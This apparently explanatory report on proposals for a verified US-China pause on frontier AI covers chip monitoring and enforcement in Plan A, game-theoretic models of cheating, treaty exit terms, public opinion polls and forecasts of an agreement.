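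The draft treaty bans much AI research, whereas Plan A makes all of it public. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see what those companies were doing. This openness would make secret work at declared laboratories harder, but a hidden project elsewhere would also have access to every new discovery. Kokotajlo says such a project could not keep up with the open ones if it had to use smuggled chips. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but less so from 2035 to 2039, when they would be paused.

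The equipment for verification would cost less than $10 billion at first and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, by Kokotajlo's estimate. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers people who find the plan Orwellian by comparing its rules for chips with American rules for medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. (The post's author contributed some of the writing in Plan A, as *Introducing Plan A* discloses.)

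Plan A would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had built since signing it. It could use remote kill switches, or it could attack data centres built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

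This would allow punishment without the Security Council and its vetoes. But by 2035, when AI does about 85 per cent of all work in the story, each government would be giving its main rival the power to shut down much of its economy.

The plan is also vague about how the two governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how they would make computing visible but contains no procedures for deciding what to do next. It is unclear what would happen if Washington thought a model was safe and Beijing did not.

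*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the note that launched the plan, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A day later, Larsen wrote in *Plan A* (2026) that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

None of this work can show whether governments would agree to a pause, because it assumes that they want one. Scher and Thiergart, for example, assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such studies can test whether technology would be an obstacle. It probably would not be if a pause shut down the large data centres, but governments that wanted to keep them running without exposing their secrets would need tools that are still some years away. Those tools might also affect whether governments want a pause, by making it less burdensome and a rival's promise easier to believe.

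### How long a pause could hold

Even a pause that both sides want may become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making AI more capable but keep buying chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This is twice the original gap, because most of the follower's progress had come from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it starts cheating later, it has more chips and catches up sooner. After two years of pause, it needs only 5.74 months, even though the capability gap has not changed. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

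Gan gives each outcome a score, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in a race and gets 1, while one that it does not catch gets 3.2. Let q be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay if

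q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 0.32. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The rate m must therefore be at least 0.383/w, so monitoring has to become more intensive as the time to respond gets shorter.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. A country will accept a cost of at most 1.5, which is what it gains from a joint pause compared with racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the time to respond, w, is at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that at month 18.9.

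| Months since the pause began | Months left to respond | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| **18.9** | 6.89 | 1.00 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so after month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Gan also calculates how other conditions would change that date:

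| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| **The follower matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | The pause cannot start |
| **A country needs two months to resume work** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |

Matching safety research makes a pause less dangerous, which makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost to the end of the planned 36 months, when a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. If the cost doubles, the countries need 13.79 months to respond but have only 12, even on the first day.

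The 18.9-month figure depends too heavily on assumptions to serve as a forecast. Gan chose the value of surviving, the value of controlling AI, the risks of catastrophe in the game and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the first two choices. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The downward trend is more reliable than the date because it follows from letting chips accumulate while development stops. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow the trend.

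The main example may overstate the prospects of a pause between the United States and China. In it, the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, whereas China has about a fifth of American computing capacity. In the closest case Gan works out, where the follower's figure is about 18 per cent, the pause fails after 2.5 months. By the same arithmetic, halving the cost of monitoring would make that pause last more than a year.

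Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. In the model, a pause requires only enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet, so about two-thirds of attempted breakouts would still succeed. Catching nine in ten breakouts from the first day would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Governments that feared a single secret superintelligence would want much better odds of catching a breakout than the model requires.

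The model also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Some of its assumptions are too pessimistic, however. One is that being overtaken would be a disaster for the leader, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the highest level of AI first. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

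Fear of AI has a mixed effect on a pause. Gan also models risks closer to those that Plan A's creators expect, with an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after catching a cheat, so its threat to resume development would not be believable. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the pause could no longer hold.

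### How a pause would end

Members of a pause also need to agree on when to resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the termination terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements. None specifies conditions under which the agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly cover how long members are committed and how a member can leave.

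| Treaty | Fixed term | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | About 14 years | 2 years |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | None | 3 months |
| **START, 1991** | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months |
| **New START, 2010** | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| **Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015** | None | 1 year, after the first 3 |

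A pause with a fixed end date is simple because nobody can dispute when it ends. But it may end before AI is safe or continue long afterwards, and companies would spend the final months preparing to race. The Soviet Union similarly prepared for nuclear tests before resuming them in 1961.

Finke thinks expert judgement could track the danger better. A council might decide when safety research had advanced far enough to end the pause, for instance by asking whether testers could still make an AI system produce harmful output. But treaty members might not accept its decision. A government that cares most about unemployment could disagree with a council that cares most about extinction, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would try to influence the outcome. Ending the pause after a period without AI accidents would be no safer, because somebody who wanted it to continue could cause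 one. The absence of accidents with existing models would also be weak evidence that more capable ones were safe.

Finke suggests an initial pause of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

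Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider starting to build the computing capacity to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond. A right to leave makes governments more willing to join, but they may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate, as they still do about North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

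Five years is more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example. The hold in Plan A would also last about five years, and the draft treaty might last for decades. Pauses this long would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. Members could instead agree to a series of shorter pauses and renew them only if monitoring had kept up, but every renewal would give each government another chance to refuse.

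## Opinion polls and forecasts

Plans for verifying a pause depend on governments wanting one. Researchers can measure this only indirectly. Pollsters have asked the public about slowing or stopping AI, and forecasters have estimated the chance of an agreement.

### How many people want a pause?

The AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, and 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent said it was moving too slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54 per cent of them still said "too fast".

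People who think AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop. Polls that asked about stopping got very different results depending on what other options they offered. The polling company Verasight asked Americans a simple question about a temporary pause (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had voters choose between pairs of policies. Public First polled six Western countries for Politico. Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

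| Poll | Sample | Choice | For the pause or ban | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verasight, July–August 2025** | 1,509 US adults | Pause AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger: support or oppose | 67% | 16% |
| **AI Policy Institute, June 2026** | 1,007 US likely voters | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| **AI Policy Institute, June 2026** | The same voters | A ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
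| **Public First, September 2026** | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for significant benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| **Data for Progress, September 2026** | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence: support or oppose | 68% | 25% |

The AI Policy Institute got both results from the same people on the same days. Their support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no rules to strict rules. Much of the two-thirds support in the simpler polls is therefore probably support for some form of control over AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar result from a September poll of 2,051 American adults, in which respondents wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it.

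However, some of the voters who rejected a ban supported a condition that could amount to one. In the same poll by the AI Policy Institute, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The UN's scientific panel found that nobody has a reliable method for this yet, so a government that applied the condition literally would have to halt such work now. The 82 per cent probably overstates support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, but the words "pause" and "ban" may also be less popular than the policy they describe.

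Results for smaller groups are less reliable. The AI Policy Institute, which used volunteers from online panels, found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel by random sampling, found people under 30 more worried than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain opposite results.

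### What if China continues?

In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered American voters, a majority would accept stricter regulation of AI even if it might give China the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In the Politico poll, 53 per cent of Canadians and Britons would let their country fall behind if that guaranteed safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). That was an easy choice, since neither country leads in AI and the question included a guarantee of safety that no country could give while others continued. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continuing, but nearly half said the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

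An older American poll by America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, though half still wanted limits. Politicians who oppose a pause can therefore win people over by talking about China, but perhaps not enough to create a majority for developing AI at full speed.

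Most Americans in the CBS poll also thought that their country had to develop AI faster than China. This is compatible with a slowdown if China slows down too, or if the United States gives up only part of its lead. These polls did not test the most important proposal here, a mutual pause that both sides could verify. The closest was an AI Policy Institute question about coordinating standards with allies, which do not include China. Coordination was supported by 55 per cent and opposed by 26 per cent.

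Evidence on support for a global ban is also thin. PauseAI puts support for a treaty banning human-level AI at over 60 per cent, but its summary does not give the question asked. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked about a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. However, it averaged the answers with those to two other questions, one about sentient robots, so the score does not measure support for a treaty.

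During the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, but most opposed it if the Soviets could cheat without being caught. Support for an AI pause may depend just as heavily on verification.

### Countries without good data

Public First polled people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Finke notes that data on limiting AI are sparse in most countries, and China, India and Russia seem to have no comparable polls on a pause. This gap is serious because any lasting pause has to include China.

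Researchers can poll people in China about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military AI, and found that people who saw AI as beneficial were much more willing to let armies use it. But people in China may hesitate to criticise a policy their government supports, so even a good poll there would be harder to interpret than one in Canada.

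Anxiety about AI may also be mostly Western. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People who like current AI can still want limits on future systems. But governments that already fear being left behind will feel little pressure to ask for a pause if their citizens are hopeful about AI.

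### Trust in the UN, and what researchers want

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 35 countries, a median of 58 per cent of people had a favourable view of the UN and 31 per cent an unfavourable one. In the United States 52 per cent were favourable, with Democrats far more positive than Republicans. The survey did not cover China or Russia. A favourable view of the UN also does not imply support for letting it decide what American companies may build.

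Americans seem open to a role for international experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations were among the top three choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. This is mildly encouraging for the UN's scientific panel, though the question did not mention the UN.

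AI researchers are more divided than the public. The largest survey of them, from late 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one. The survey is now three years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds as AI improved.

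*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a newer survey on a narrower subject, AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be them. On a scale where zero was neutral, the public leaned slightly towards governments discouraging the development of such systems, with an average of 0.30, while AI researchers leaned against it, at −0.53. The researchers also leaned slightly against governments encouraging development, so they may have wanted governments to stay out.

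The July 2026 statement by laboratory staff and September's public warnings suggest that worry has grown since then. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. But people who sign statements or speak out are not a random sample of researchers, so nobody can tell from their views what a typical researcher would now choose.

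### Can a majority get its way?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in 2023, but warns that public concern does not necessarily change policy. Polls in 2025 and 2026 found similar support, which suggests that opinion has not changed much, although their questions differed too much to show a precise trend. No pause has taken place despite this apparent majority support.

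American leaders have been willing to disregard those majorities. In September 2026 some Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. According to CBS News, he replied that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this may do him little political harm, because voters who want a pause have no obvious party to vote for. Only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

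People answering a poll about AI also don't have to weigh it against everything else they care about, as they do when electing a candidate. In November 1982 voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums on the nuclear freeze approved it. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported it.

The nuclear freeze movement may have helped push Reagan towards negotiating, and he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Historians disagree about how much the movement mattered. If it did matter, public support for an AI pause could make a president more willing to talk to Beijing, even without deciding an election.

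Leaders can change opinion too. In September, 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill, but some of them would probably drop it if Trump campaigned against it, and more might support a pause if he negotiated one himself. Many people also have little experience with AI on which to base their views. According to Magyar Nemzet, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thinks fear of AI is running ahead of experience, and points out that a third of the people in the Politico poll had never used it or had used it only very rarely. Using AI more might reassure them, or it might show them how capable the technology has become.

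### Forecasts of an agreement

There is no good forecast of whether the United States and China will agree on a verified pause. The rough ones come mostly from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about treaties that control or monitor AI development, and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether the two countries will sign one. Metaculus also has a question about an agreement to limit frontier AI. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market about an international moratorium, which Mantic lists.

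| Forecast made | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | US and China are parties to an AI treaty | Before 2030 | 20% |
| **January 2025** | US and China have signed an AI treaty | Before 2030 | 35% |
| **August 2025** | US and China are parties to an AI treaty | Before 2030 | 17% |
| **March 2026** | International moratorium on frontier AI | End of 2033 | 23% |
| **June 2026** | US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% |

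Forecasters gave much higher odds for signing a treaty than for being party to one. Part of the gap makes sense, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. But only 19 people had answered the question about signing, so the gap may mostly reflect who they were.

The forecast fell from 20 to 17 per cent as the time left before 2030 grew shorter. It would have fallen to about 17 even if the yearly chance of a treaty had stayed the same, so the drop is not a sign of growing pessimism.

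The last two forecasts in the table also roughly agree. A 9 per cent chance over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 becomes about 25 per cent by the end of 2033 if the yearly chance stays constant. The Manifold market has the strictest terms, requiring a halt or strict limits on frontier training that are binding or enforced, but few people have bet in it. A real-money market on whether a major AI company would pause its research had also attracted only about $5,000 in bets by June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*.

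All these forecasts were made before September 2026, when companies called for a slowdown and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, so they cannot show whether those events made a pause more likely.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China will not sign an AI treaty on their present course, though they are less pessimistic about some other kinds of deal. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI accident that kills people to bring Trump and Xi together for direct talks, but he thinks the technology to verify China's compliance does not yet exist.

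U.S. presidents can make deals without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved the 1972 missile limits by ordinary majorities, and the Senate never voted on the 2015 Iran deal as a treaty. Trump and Xi could similarly agree on a pause that Metaculus would not count as a treaty.

The accuracy of such forecasts is also hard to check. Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty before 2025 a 1 per cent chance, and none appeared, but almost anyone would have predicted that. If one forecaster gives a pause a 3 per cent chance and another gives it 20, and no pause happens, the result hardly shows which forecaster was better, because both thought a pause unlikely. Comparing their accuracy would take many similar events, and there have been very few agreements to halt an important technology.

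AI may eventually help with such forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened, among the remaining challenges. Whether Trump and Xi would agree to a pause after a deadly AI accident is one such question.
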